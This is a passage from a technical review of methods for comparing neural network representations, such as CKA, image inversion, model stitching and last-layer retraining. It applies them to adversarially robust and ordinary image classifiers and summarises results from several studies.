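Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same method in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They start the search from random pixels and compare the second network's representation of the inverted images with its own representation of the originals. A high CKA means that changes with no effect on the first network have little effect on the second. They tested pairs of ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, with an $L_2$ limit of 1 for the robust ones. The table gives two figures where each network was used in turn as the source of the inverted images.

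| Networks compared | CKA on ordinary images | Similarity on inverted images | Same label on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Two robust networks | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
| Robust network, given images inverted through an ordinary one | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% |
| Ordinary network, given images inverted through a robust one | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% |

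CKA on ordinary images was slightly higher for the two ordinary networks than for the two robust ones, so it did not predict how differently the pairs would behave on inverted images. The inversion-based score did, but it used the same inverted images on which Nanda and colleagues compared the labels. It predicts better partly because its inputs already reveal the difference in behaviour, as the images with random dots did in ReSi's shortcut test.

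The last two rows show an asymmetry that Jones and colleagues also found. Images inverted through the robust network contain features that the ordinary network often responds to. For images inverted through the ordinary network, however, the robust network's labels matched only 14% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, had used attacks to reach the related conclusion that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network the study tested.

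Nanda and colleagues also found high scores between robust networks of different architectures, which supports the claim of convergence. The training method made more difference. They trained three ResNet18s, one with standard adversarial training and the others with two variants, TRADES and MART. The networks had similar accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, but most inversion-based scores between them were only around 0.5. This suggests that large, visible changes to the inverted images are not enough to produce a high score, so the high scores between networks trained the same way reflect something they share. It also means that robustness alone doesn't determine the representation.

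### Which layers and which attacks

The studies so far mostly compared the last hidden layer. Cianfarani and colleagues used CKA to compare all layers, training on CIFAR-10 and on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. In ordinary networks, layers resembled their neighbours but not distant layers, whereas in robust networks even distant layers were similar, and more so with a larger $\varepsilon$. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a lack of specialisation. Robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture represented ordinary images very differently.

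Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each layer's representation of ordinary images with its representation of the same images under attack. In ordinary networks, the two were similar for up to the first third of the network, and CKA fell almost to zero by the last layer. In robust networks, they stayed similar until about the last ten layers. During training, the first two of the network's three blocks were close to their final state after 10 of 100 passes through the data, but the later layers kept changing, sometimes abruptly, and more so under adversarial training. The researchers link these changes to overfitting. Their robust network classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly, compared with 44.2% of attacked test images.

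To test whether the type of attack matters, they trained networks against five types: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, JPEG compression distortions, patterned noise called Gabor noise, and artificial snow. Networks trained against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks were about as similar as two networks trained against the same attack, which makes sense because both attacks make small changes to individual pixels. The $L_\infty$ network was closer to the JPEG network than to the Gabor or snow networks. The snow network was closest to the Gabor network, although the two attacks look nothing alike.

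These comparisons support a limited form of convergence among networks that learn to resist related attacks. They provide less evidence about behaviour. Cianfarani and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the gap between layer-by-layer similarity and overall measures such as accuracy.

### The retest of 2025

Jones and colleagues had mostly measured representations, relied heavily on CKA, and used only ImageNet. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich also measured predictions, and added three similarity measures and two datasets. They used convolutional networks, the standard type for images before transformers, and trained them on adversarial perturbations with limited $L_2$ size.

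| Dataset | Architectures | Values of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 7, from ResNet-18 to a wide ResNet with 223 million weights | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 |
| ImageNet100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) | 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 |

Two of the ImageNet-1k architectures were missing at some intermediate levels. The researchers compared only networks trained on the same dataset with the same $\varepsilon$, so seven architectures give 21 pairs. For each pair, they compared the last hidden layers using linear CKA, Procrustes, the Jaccard measure with ten neighbours, and RTD. They also measured the agreement rate and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities. They took all these measurements on ordinary images and on inverted images generated from each network of the pair in turn.

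On ImageNet-1k, representations of ordinary images grew more similar on all four measures as $\varepsilon$ rose, so the result was not an artefact of CKA. Some of the other measures did give lower similarity than earlier work had reported. Yet the average agreement between predictions on ordinary images fell. The divergence between predicted probabilities did not shrink consistently, and it varied more between pairs of networks at high robustness.

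The trend in representations did not hold consistently on the other datasets. On ordinary images from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the Jaccard measure had a statistically significant rank correlation with $\varepsilon$. Similarity on ImageNet100 was high, which left less room for a rise, and four architectures give only six pairs at each level of $\varepsilon$. Similarity on CIFAR-10 was not high, so it had plenty of room to rise.

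The quality of the CIFAR-10 networks may be part of the reason. At $\varepsilon=1$ their accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%, and ResNet-18 was more accurate at $\varepsilon=0.5$ than at 0.25, which suggests that some networks were trained better than others. These differences in training quality could hide a tendency to converge. But Nanda and colleagues trained two robust and two ordinary ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with only the seed differing within each pair, and the robust pair was no more similar on ordinary images than the ordinary pair.

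### How much of the disagreement comes from lower accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images, so they can disagree more often. The accuracies of the smallest and largest ImageNet-1k networks show how large this effect could be. Two networks with accuracies $a$ and $b$ can agree on at most $1-\lvert a-b\rvert$ of the images, and they must agree on at least $a+b-1$ if that is positive. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share $ab$ of the images.

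| | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy of Wide ResNet-50-4 | 77.9% | 69.7% |
| Highest possible agreement | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Both right, if successes are unrelated | 54.4% | 37.0% |
| Lowest possible agreement | 47.7% | 22.8% |

Klabunde and colleagues compared the observed agreement with such limits and found it well below the maximum, so greater differences in accuracy did not force agreement down. Lower accuracy can still reduce agreement without forcing it down, as the row for unrelated successes shows. However, agreement rose with robustness when measured as a position between the lowest and highest possible values. Klabunde and colleagues give this little weight because the lower limit is unrealistic. To reach it, two networks would have to be right together as rarely as possible and never give the same wrong answer.

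The fall in agreement is thus weak evidence that robust networks process images less similarly than ordinary ones do. A score that adjusts for accuracy, such as the Cohen's kappa that Bo and colleagues used, would test this more fairly. But the raw agreement rate is the relevant measure for predicting behaviour. Guessing one robust network's labels for ordinary photographs from another's would produce more errors than doing the same with two ordinary networks, even though the robust networks' representations are more alike.

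### Tracing the disagreement to the readout

Two networks might represent most images almost identically and a minority very differently, and disagree only about that minority. Their average similarity over all images could then be high despite the disagreements. Klabunde and colleagues tested this explanation with the most robust ImageNet-1k networks, those trained at $\varepsilon=3$, by measuring similarity separately for images on which a pair of networks agreed and images on which they disagreed.

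Three of the four measures, CKA, Procrustes and RTD, gave higher similarity for the images on which the networks disagreed. Only the Jaccard measure gave lower similarity, and its medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten. Klabunde and colleagues do not explain the higher scores. Sample size might contribute, since chance raises CKA when there are fewer inputs, and a pair of networks that agrees on most images has fewer disagreeing images to compare. In any case, the networks did not represent the disagreeing images markedly differently, as they would have to if differences in representation explained the disagreement.

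Two networks with similar representations can still label an image differently if it lies close to the boundary between two classes. ImageNet-1k has many easily confused classes, such as dog breeds. If two breeds have nearly equal scores, a slight difference between the networks' readouts is enough to change the label.

Klabunde and colleagues therefore examined the readout, which in these networks is a single linear classifier. They froze the representations of the networks trained at $\varepsilon=3$ and replaced the original classifiers with new ones, trained from random weights in 30 passes through the standard ImageNet-1k training set. The new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original classifiers of either the robust or the ordinary networks did.

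The new classifiers were less accurate on ordinary images than the original networks, and they lost some robustness. The lower accuracy makes the result more convincing, because it would normally reduce agreement. Falling accuracy therefore can't be the only reason the original robust networks disagreed. The exception was ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed badly and whose pairs with other networks formed a separate cluster with low agreement. ResNet-18 was also the least accurate of the original networks at $\varepsilon=3$, so its representation may have been harder for a linear classifier to use.

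Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge. If a network's layers converge in order from first to last, the original classifier receives stable inputs only late in training, while a new classifier trained on a frozen representation has them from the start. Cianfarani and colleagues found that later layers converged most slowly and that adversarial training made them less stable, which is consistent with this explanation.

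Other explanations are possible, because the new classifiers differed from the old ones in other ways too. They seem to have been trained on ordinary images, whereas the original classifiers were trained on attacked ones. They may also have relied on different parts of the representation. Gradient descent favours the directions of largest variance, which CKA also emphasises. Classifiers that relied mainly on these directions would agree more, because the networks are most alike there, and would be less accurate if they neglected finer distinctions. Training new classifiers on attacked images would show how much the choice of images matters.

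It would also help to retrain classifiers on ordinary networks ($\varepsilon=0$), because Klabunde and colleagues compared their new classifiers only with the original ones. If retraining raised agreement just as much there, the greater similarity of robust representations would explain little of the gain.

The loss of robustness shows that the readout also affects resistance to attacks. The representations were frozen, so an attacked image moved the activations as far as before. A linear classifier multiplies that movement by its weights, so a new classifier with larger weights, or weights that point in more vulnerable directions, can change its answer when the old one would not. Retraining only the classifier changed accuracy, robustness and agreement with other networks.

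### How much of the convergence claim survives

The best remaining support comes from inverted images. As networks became more robust, their representations of these images became more similar on all three datasets, and their predictions agreed more on ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10. An image inverted through one network contains the features that network uses, but lacks many that usually accompany them. If another network gives the image the same label, it probably responds to some of the same features.

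This can be true while agreement on ordinary photographs falls, because ordinary networks agree fairly often on photographs but much less on inverted images, which still look like the seed to the second network. Robust training lowers agreement on photographs, at least partly by reducing accuracy, and raises agreement on inverted images, at least partly because those images change more visibly. Klabunde and colleagues note that agreement on inverted images remained well below what universal networks should show.

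They conclude that some parts of robust networks are universal and others differ. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks work inside, may well be able to apply findings about the features in one robust network to another with similar training. Findings about the first network's final decisions are less likely to carry over, unless someone retrains the readouts.

Two robust networks can still differ in which images they represent alike. Nanda and colleagues also searched for worst-case images, which one network represents almost exactly like the original image and the other represents as differently as possible. On these images, the similarity score for two robust ResNet18s fell from about 0.94 to below 0.10, barely higher than for two ordinary ones. The two robust networks had the same architecture, training data and protection against attacks, and differed only in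 their random seed.

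## Joining halves of networks that rely on different features

CKA and the other similarity scores compare two representations without involving either network's readout, although differences between readouts seem to explain much of the disagreement between robust ImageNet networks. Model stitching includes the readout by connecting the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and testing whether the combination still gives the right answers. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015.

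### How stitching works

Call the network that supplies the early layers the front network, $f$, and the network that supplies the late layers the end network, $g$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut both trained networks after a layer $l$, usually the same layer in each.
2. Insert a new stitching layer, $T$, between the front network's early layers, $f_{\le l}$, and the end network's late layers, $g_{>l}$.
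3. Freeze all the weights that come from the two original networks and train only $T$, using labelled images.
4. Measure the joined network's accuracy on test images and compare it with the end network's own accuracy.

For an input $x$, the joined network computes

$$F(x)=g_{>l}\big(T(f_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

and step 3 looks for the $T$ that minimises the average loss $\ell(F(x),y)$, where $y$ is the correct label.

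The stitching layer $T$ is necessary because even two networks that differ only in the order of their units would fail if connected directly. But $T$ must be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. In image networks it is usually a 1 × 1 convolution. The activations of a convolutional layer form a stack of grids, called channels. A 1 × 1 convolution recombines the channels in the same way at every position of the grid, so it can't move information from one part of the image to another. A 1 × 1 convolution with 64 channels on each side has 4,160 weights, and one with 512 has about 263,000, compared with about 11 million in a whole ResNet-18.

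### Why success might mean similarity

The best-known argument for the method comes from *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021). The end network's late layers learned to work with a particular kind of activation. If $T$ is too simple to compute new features, the joined network can succeed only if the front network already represents the features those layers use, in a form that $T$ can convert by simple recombination. Two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations should therefore fail when joined.

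Bansal and colleagues found that joining almost always succeeded. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds could be joined at every layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. ResNet-50s trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures could be joined to one trained on labels with at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the extra error never exceeded 3 points. They concluded that successful networks learn much the same representations, and that CKA often fails to detect this.

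"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" gives several reasons to prefer stitching to CKA. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can ignore the new units. The result of stitching is also directly meaningful because it is a loss of accuracy. Stitching is directional too, so it can suggest that one representation is better than another. For example, replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 raised its accuracy.

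To check that $T$ was not learning the task, they also used an untrained front network. The joined network did badly, especially when the join was deep. They kept the late layers frozen because retraining all of them along with $T$ could give good results even with an untrained front.

Almudévar and Ortega analysed joins in which the end network's readout makes the best possible use of its representation and $T$ can be any function. They showed that the joined network matches the end network's loss exactly when the front network's representation contains all the information about the label that the end network's does. Success in one direction does not establish similarity. A layer's input always joins successfully to its output, because $T$ can copy the layer, but the reverse join may fail if the layer discards something the task needs. They therefore recommend testing both directions and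 taking the worse result.

Even if two networks pass the test in both directions, this shows less than Bansal and colleagues inferred, because the theorem concerns information about the label. If every 7 in a dataset has a blue background and no other digit does, colour and shape give the same information about the label. A network that represents only colour and one that represents only shape would pass the test in both directions.

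### Robust and ordinary networks

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested stitching on ResNet-18s that were trained on CIFAR-10 and known to behave differently. The ordinary network classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. Two robust networks, trained with different forms of adversarial training, classified 84.6% and 80.2% of unaltered images correctly, and 56.7% and 52.1% under attack. The researchers joined the networks after each of their eight blocks.

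They first trained $T$ for ordinary accuracy. Every combination worked at every layer. The joined network was about as accurate as the two originals, scoring between them, or above both when both were robust. Cianfarani and colleagues had found that robust and ordinary networks represent images very differently according to CKA, so the two methods give conflicting results for such pairs. But robust accuracy usually disappeared, as the middle column of the table shows.

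| Front and end networks | Robust accuracy, $T$ trained on ordinary images | Robust accuracy, $T$ trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary front, robust end | Lost after the first few layers | Partly kept, only for joins near the input |
| Robust front, ordinary end | Lost, except for joins near the output | Lost, except for joins near the output |
| Two different robust networks | Lost in the first half of the network | Kept at every layer |
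| A robust network joined to itself | Lost in the first half of the network | Mostly kept at every layer |

The last row is a control in which both halves come from the same robust network, so the representations on either side of the join are identical and $T$ could leave them unchanged. But training $T$ on ordinary images still raised accuracy at almost every layer and lowered robust accuracy about as much as joining two different robust networks did. One small layer trained for accuracy is therefore enough to reduce robustness, so a loss of robustness after this kind of training is not evidence that two representations differ.

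A fairer test uses adversarial training on the stitching layer $T$ alone to make it robust. When Balogh and Jelasity did this, pairs of robust networks kept both ordinary and robust accuracy wherever the researchers joined them, while pairs of one robust and one ordinary network mostly did not. When $T$ was trained only on attacked images, some of these mismatched pairs assigned most images to a single class. Assigning every image to one class guarantees 10% robust accuracy when ten classes are equally common, and training apparently produced nothing better. Training on equal parts attacked and unaltered images often restored ordinary accuracy but not robustness.

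The exception is near the output, where ordinary layers could replace a robust network's own with little loss of robustness. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that by this depth both networks have sorted images into one cluster per class, so the remaining layers do the same job in each. They tested this by replacing the last few layers of a CIFAR-10 network with those of a network trained to read house numbers. After they trained $T$ on CIFAR-10, the joined network still recognised CIFAR-10 objects.

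Whether robust and ordinary networks count as compatible depends on which behaviour is tested. Someone who tested only accuracy would have found them interchangeable at every layer, and would have badly mispredicted how they behave under attack. The house-number result is a further problem, because it shows that a join can succeed between networks trained to recognise different things.

### A colour network joined to a digit network

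Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained networks to rely on different features. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that each digit had its own colour and either colour or shape was enough to identify it. They trained one ResNet-18 on digits with random backgrounds, so that only shape predicted the label, and others to classify the background colour. They then trained and tested the stitching layer on the images in which colour and digit matched.

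On images whose background colour matched the digit, the digit network alone was right 97.8% of the time. When the front of a colour network was joined to it before the first block, accuracy rose to 99.9%. By the usual standard, the two networks are fully compatible. But they give different answers when the background doesn't match the digit, because the colour network relies on colour and the digit network relies on shape.

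The results also cast doubt on using stitching to rank representations. A network trained on plain colour patches raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, which would mean that the colour-patch network has the better representation. But the digit network also raised the colour-patch network's accuracy, from 68.6% to 98.5%, which would mean the opposite. Joining the digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the stitching layer does more than translate between representations.

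A colour network might still pass on some information about shape because the images contain digits, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They joined a front network that had seen only colour patches to an end network that had seen only greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone. The joined network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the digit network by itself.

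The 99.0% is for recognising handwritten digits, and the 100% is for the much easier task of sorting ten plain colours. An untrained front network also reached 100%, as did the digit network joined to itself, so the test detected no benefit from the colour network's training. A defender of stitching could reply that the untrained control of Bansal and colleagues would have shown that this setting was too easy. Smith and colleagues answer that nobody required users of the method to pass that control, and that the success of untrained networks supports their point. The control does not clearly resolve the problem in the test with matching colours and digits either, because untrained fronts did worse there than trained ones but still better than the digit network alone.

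Weakening the stitching layer by penalising large weights in $T$ did not help distinguish networks that rely on different features. When a colour network was joined to a digit network, a mild penalty left accuracy at 99.9% or higher. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy to about 10% for joins near the output, but it did the same to a network joined to itself.

### ImageNet, birdsong and random noise

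Smith and colleagues then removed the front network. For each of the ten digit classes, they drew a random vector of activations and made 6,000 noisy copies. They fed these vectors through a stitching layer into the network trained on digits with random backgrounds, which matched its usual accuracy.

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s and larger datasets. One network was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and another on Stylized ImageNet, in which Geirhos and colleagues had replaced the textures so that a network has to rely more on shape. A third learned to recognise ten bird species from pictures of the sound frequencies in their songs. The stitching layer was trained on the front network's kind of input, which for joins to the birdsong network meant photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy of joins at three depths and the accuracy that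 Smith and colleagues required to count a join as successful.

| Front → end | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the final classifier | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |

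The network trained on ordinary photographs could be joined to the one trained on stylised images at several layers. The reverse failed, but this is probably weak evidence about texture and shape. The stylised network alone classifies only 56.2% of stylised images correctly, so the joined network was very unlikely to reach the required 76.1%. Near the output, each joined network's accuracy was close to that of its front network (74.3% against 76.1% in the first order, and 49.2% against 56.2% in the reverse), so the test mainly measured how well the front network had separated the classes. For the birdsong network, the required accuracy comes from a different task, so passing the test shows only that the network's late layers can sort ten kinds of photograph.

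### Success by relabelling clusters

Smith and colleagues explain these results by clustering, as Balogh and Jelasity had explained the joins near the output. Suppose the front network's activations form one tight cluster per class, with centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$. For each class, choose an activation vector $t_k$ that the end network's late layers label as class $k$. If the centres are in general position and the layer has at least $K-1$ dimensions, there is a linear map plus a constant such that

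$$T(\mu_k)=t_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

Ten classes need only nine dimensions, and even the narrowest layers of a ResNet-18 have at least that many. If the clusters are tight enough, every input near $\mu_k$ is mapped near $t_k$ and gets the label $k$.

For example, suppose a colour network represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), and a digit network gives the label "0" to the activations (3, −1) and "1" to (−2, 4). The map

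$$T(u_1,u_2)=u_1\,(3,-1)+u_2\,(-2,4)$$

turns red into "0" and green into "1". Swapping the two vectors turns red into "1" and green into "0". The map works equally well whether the clusters come from colours, photographs or random numbers, because it depends only on where their centres are.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Smith and colleagues cut a digit network in two and rejoined the halves with a stitching layer trained on labels shifted by one, so that a 0 counted as a 1. This worked well in the later layers and less well in the early ones, where the classes are probably less clustered. Success here can't mean that the front network represents an input as the end network expects, because the network would then have to represent 0 and 1 alike, and it tells them apart. In the second experiment, they increased the radius of the clusters of random noise from 0.5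 to 1, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, compared with 98% for the digit network itself.

Clustering doesn't guarantee a successful join at every layer. Joining the noise to the ImageNet network failed at the first two positions. Smith and colleagues say this may be because 20 passes through the data were too few. They also object to Huh and colleagues citing successful joins in support of the Platonic representation hypothesis, because noise, photographs and birdsong give networks no shared model of reality to converge on.

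The results are weaker evidence against scores such as CKA, which the experiments did not test. In ReSi's shortcut test, such scores distinguished between image networks that relied on a coloured dot to different degrees, but the test used images where the dot no longer matched the class.

### Matching activations directly

The usual stitching layer is free to relabel clusters because its only goal is the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, recommend a different goal, called direct matching. For each image, the stitching layer should reproduce the activations that the end network itself would have had at that layer:

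$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert T(f_{\le l}(x))-g_{\le l}(x)\big\rVert$$

Finding $T$ this way needs no labels, and a least-squares calculation on 100 images was enough. The researchers then measured the joined network's accuracy as before.

They were following up a warning by Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), who found in *Model Stitching* that a late layer of one small ResNet could be joined to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitching layer was producing activations that differed from those the end network normally receives but happened to give similar results.

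To test this suspicion, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally receives. The detectors could almost always tell the output of a task-trained stitching layer from normal activations, even when the joined network's accuracy was excellent. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Training sometimes produced abnormal activations even when a layer was joined to itself and $T$ started as the identity map. Joins made by direct matching produced normal activations when they worked well.

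They also checked whether each method could find a layer's true match, using ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. A layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same depth in a network that differs only in its seed.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet-18 | Different seeds, transformer |
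|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy of the joined network | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-trained stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Direct matching never did, although it was hardly better than chance at matching transformers with different seeds. Direct matching also did well when Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests of Ding and colleagues, in which a measure should respond to deleted components and ignore differences between seeds. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets, its rank correlations were 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.72 and 0.97 for CKA and 0.72 and 0.92 for Procrustes. Procrustes did much worse on some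 other networks and datasets, so the good results Ding and colleagues reported for it on BERT do not hold generally.

Direct matching rules out the shifted labels, because the target for an image of a 0 is the end network's own response to that image. It also rules out random noise, because noise vectors have no images to pair them with. But it can still miss the difference between relying on colour and relying on shape. If every 7 has a blue background, the best least-squares map sends the blue cluster to the average activation for a 7. The remaining error comes from variation among different 7s, which is small in the deep layers of a good classifier.

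Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found this in practice in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with a few added pixels whose colour indicated the class, and joined it to a network trained on the ordinary images. Without the added pixels, the first network did little better than guessing. Direct matching often gave low similarity in the earlier layers but high similarity in the deep ones.

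Direct matching can also leave the outputs far apart despite a close match at the join, because later layers may amplify small errors. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, observed this with SigLIP2, a model trained partly on captions, as the front network and DINOv2 as the end network. The remaining distance at the join was tiny, but the distance at the last layer was much larger, especially for early joins. They got better results by training $T$ to reproduce the end network's final activations.

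Their work also shows that a failed join is hard to interpret. When they swapped the two models to put DINOv2 in front and joined them after the second of 24 layers, training $T$ for the task from a random start gave 25.1% accuracy on satellite images. Training $T$ first to match the final activations, and then for the task, gave 51.7%. The representations were the same in both cases, so the first failure came from the training. Balogh and Jelasity say that task-trained stitching can still provide evidence that two networks are not similar, but that evidence depends on how well the search for $T$ was done.

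### Testing what the front network ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues trace the problem to the images used to train the stitching layer. If colour and shape always go together in those images, no training goal can separate them. Their method, invariance-aware stitching, therefore trains $T$ on artificial images that keep what the front network responds to and change the rest. They make them by image inversion, much as Nanda and colleagues did:

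1. Invert each training image $x$ through the front network's early layers, starting from random pixels, to get an image $x'$ with $f_{\le l}(x')\approx f_{\le l}(x)$.
2. Show $x'$ to the complete end network and record its response, $g(x')$.
3. Train $T$ so that the joined network gives the same response to $x'$.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images, and compare its class probabilities with those of the end network.

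The front network barely distinguishes $x$ from $x'$, so the joined network can't either. After training, therefore,

$$F(x)\approx F(x')\approx g(x')$$

The joined network can agree with the end network on the ordinary image $x$ only if $g(x')\approx g(x)$, that is, if the end network also gives similar outputs for the two images. Suppose the front network responds only to the coloured pixels. Then $x'$ needs to keep those pixels, but the rest of the image can be meaningless. The end network relies on the object, so it gives more or less arbitrary answers to such images, and $T$ learns to reproduce them.

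In the experiment with coloured pixels, agreement quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper, whereas ordinary stitching had indicated high similarity in the deep layers. Agreement fell more steeply the less the two networks had in common. It fell least for a network joined to itself, then for one trained from a different seed, then for one trained without labels, and most for the one that relied on the pixels.

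The method also prevents the stitching layer from using clues that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to one trained on CIFAR-10, and added the coloured pixels only to the images used for the join. With ordinary stitching, the joined network depended on the pixels under every training goal, including direct matching. With the artificial images, the dependence was often close to zero.

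If $T$ learns from the correct label of $x$ instead of the end network's response to $x'$, the results look like those of ordinary stitching, because the training doesn't take into account how the end network treats $x'$. Three other targets work: the end network's class probabilities, its activations at the join, and its activations at the join and every later hidden layer. None was best for every architecture. With class probabilities as the target, some transformers still relied on the added pixels, though to a lesser extent, and a large vision transformer failed even when joined to itself.

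Athanasiadis and colleagues also repeated the comparison of robust and ordinary networks, using separate stitching layers for unaltered and attacked images. With ordinary stitching, the two kinds of network had seemed compatible on unaltered images. With the artificial images, the similarity was clearly lower, and pairs of robust networks scored highest. This is consistent with the partial convergence that Jones, Nanda and their colleagues found.

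A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The artificial images look nothing like photographs, and ordinary networks often differ in how they respond to such images. Two ordinary networks with different seeds may therefore score low even if they rely on the same features of real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to check the scores against. They rely instead on cases where the correct ranking seems obvious, all involving image classifiers.

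A high score also doesn't guarantee that the two networks behave alike, because no form of stitching uses the front network's own readout. The two networks described earlier represent shape and texture identically but weight them 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. If $T$ changes nothing, the joined network is an exact copy of the end network, so it passes ordinary stitching, direct matching and the invariance-aware test perfectly. But the front network, with its own readout, would classify a cat with an elephant's skin differently.

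## The same features, used with more or less reliance on texture

The two networks that disagree about a cat with an elephant's skin are invented, but researchers can make a real pair like them by freezing one network's representation and training a new readout on it. The frozen layer is the same in both networks, so it gets a perfect score on any similarity measure, and every difference in behaviour comes from the readout.

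### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this approach to make networks rely less on shortcuts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way on all the training data.
2. Discard its final linear classifier and freeze everything else.
3. Assemble a second set of images, often much smaller, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
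4. Train a new linear classifier on the network's representation of those images.

Networks that depend on a shortcut often represent the proper features too. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, 95% of the training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it and measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background. The lowest accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the landscapes with plain grey, the lowest was 93.7%, so the network could recognise the birds without the misleading backgrounds.

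They also found that the network's class scores for a whole image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The readout therefore works much like the weighted sum of shape and texture in the cat example, and retraining can change the weights. In their main test on Waterbirds, retraining raised the lowest group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because using the background helps on images where it matches the bird, and the average gives those images the most weight.

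A new readout can't recover a feature that the network never learned properly. Kirichenko and colleagues made artificial images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly during training, no new readout could identify the vehicle with high accuracy, but one could when 1% of the training images were exceptions.

The method also worked on networks trained on ImageNet. A test of reliance on backgrounds used nine broad ImageNet classes. A readout trained on the original photographs correctly classified 92% of objects shown against black, but only 86% of those shown against randomly chosen backgrounds. Retraining it on images with random backgrounds improved both figures. Retraining it on a mixture of these images and the originals also improved both, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

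For texture, they retrained the readout on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted by Geirhos and colleagues. The table compares the results with those of ResNet-50s trained in full on various images. ImageNet-R consists of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
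| Trained on ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Same representation, new readout trained on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Same representation, new readout trained on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Trained in full on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Trained in full on both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Trained in full on both, then fine-tuned on ordinary images | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

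The first three networks have exactly the same representation of every image, but their shape bias differs by up to 12.6 points and their ImageNet accuracy by up to 10.9. Similar representations therefore don't imply similar behaviour, and this counterexample doesn't depend on an unusual network or a carefully chosen measure.

However, the readout explains only part of shape bias. Training the whole network on stylised images raises shape bias by 60 points, while retraining only the readout on the same images raises it by about a fifth as much. With only the readout retrained, the network still classifies images by texture about twice as often as by shape.

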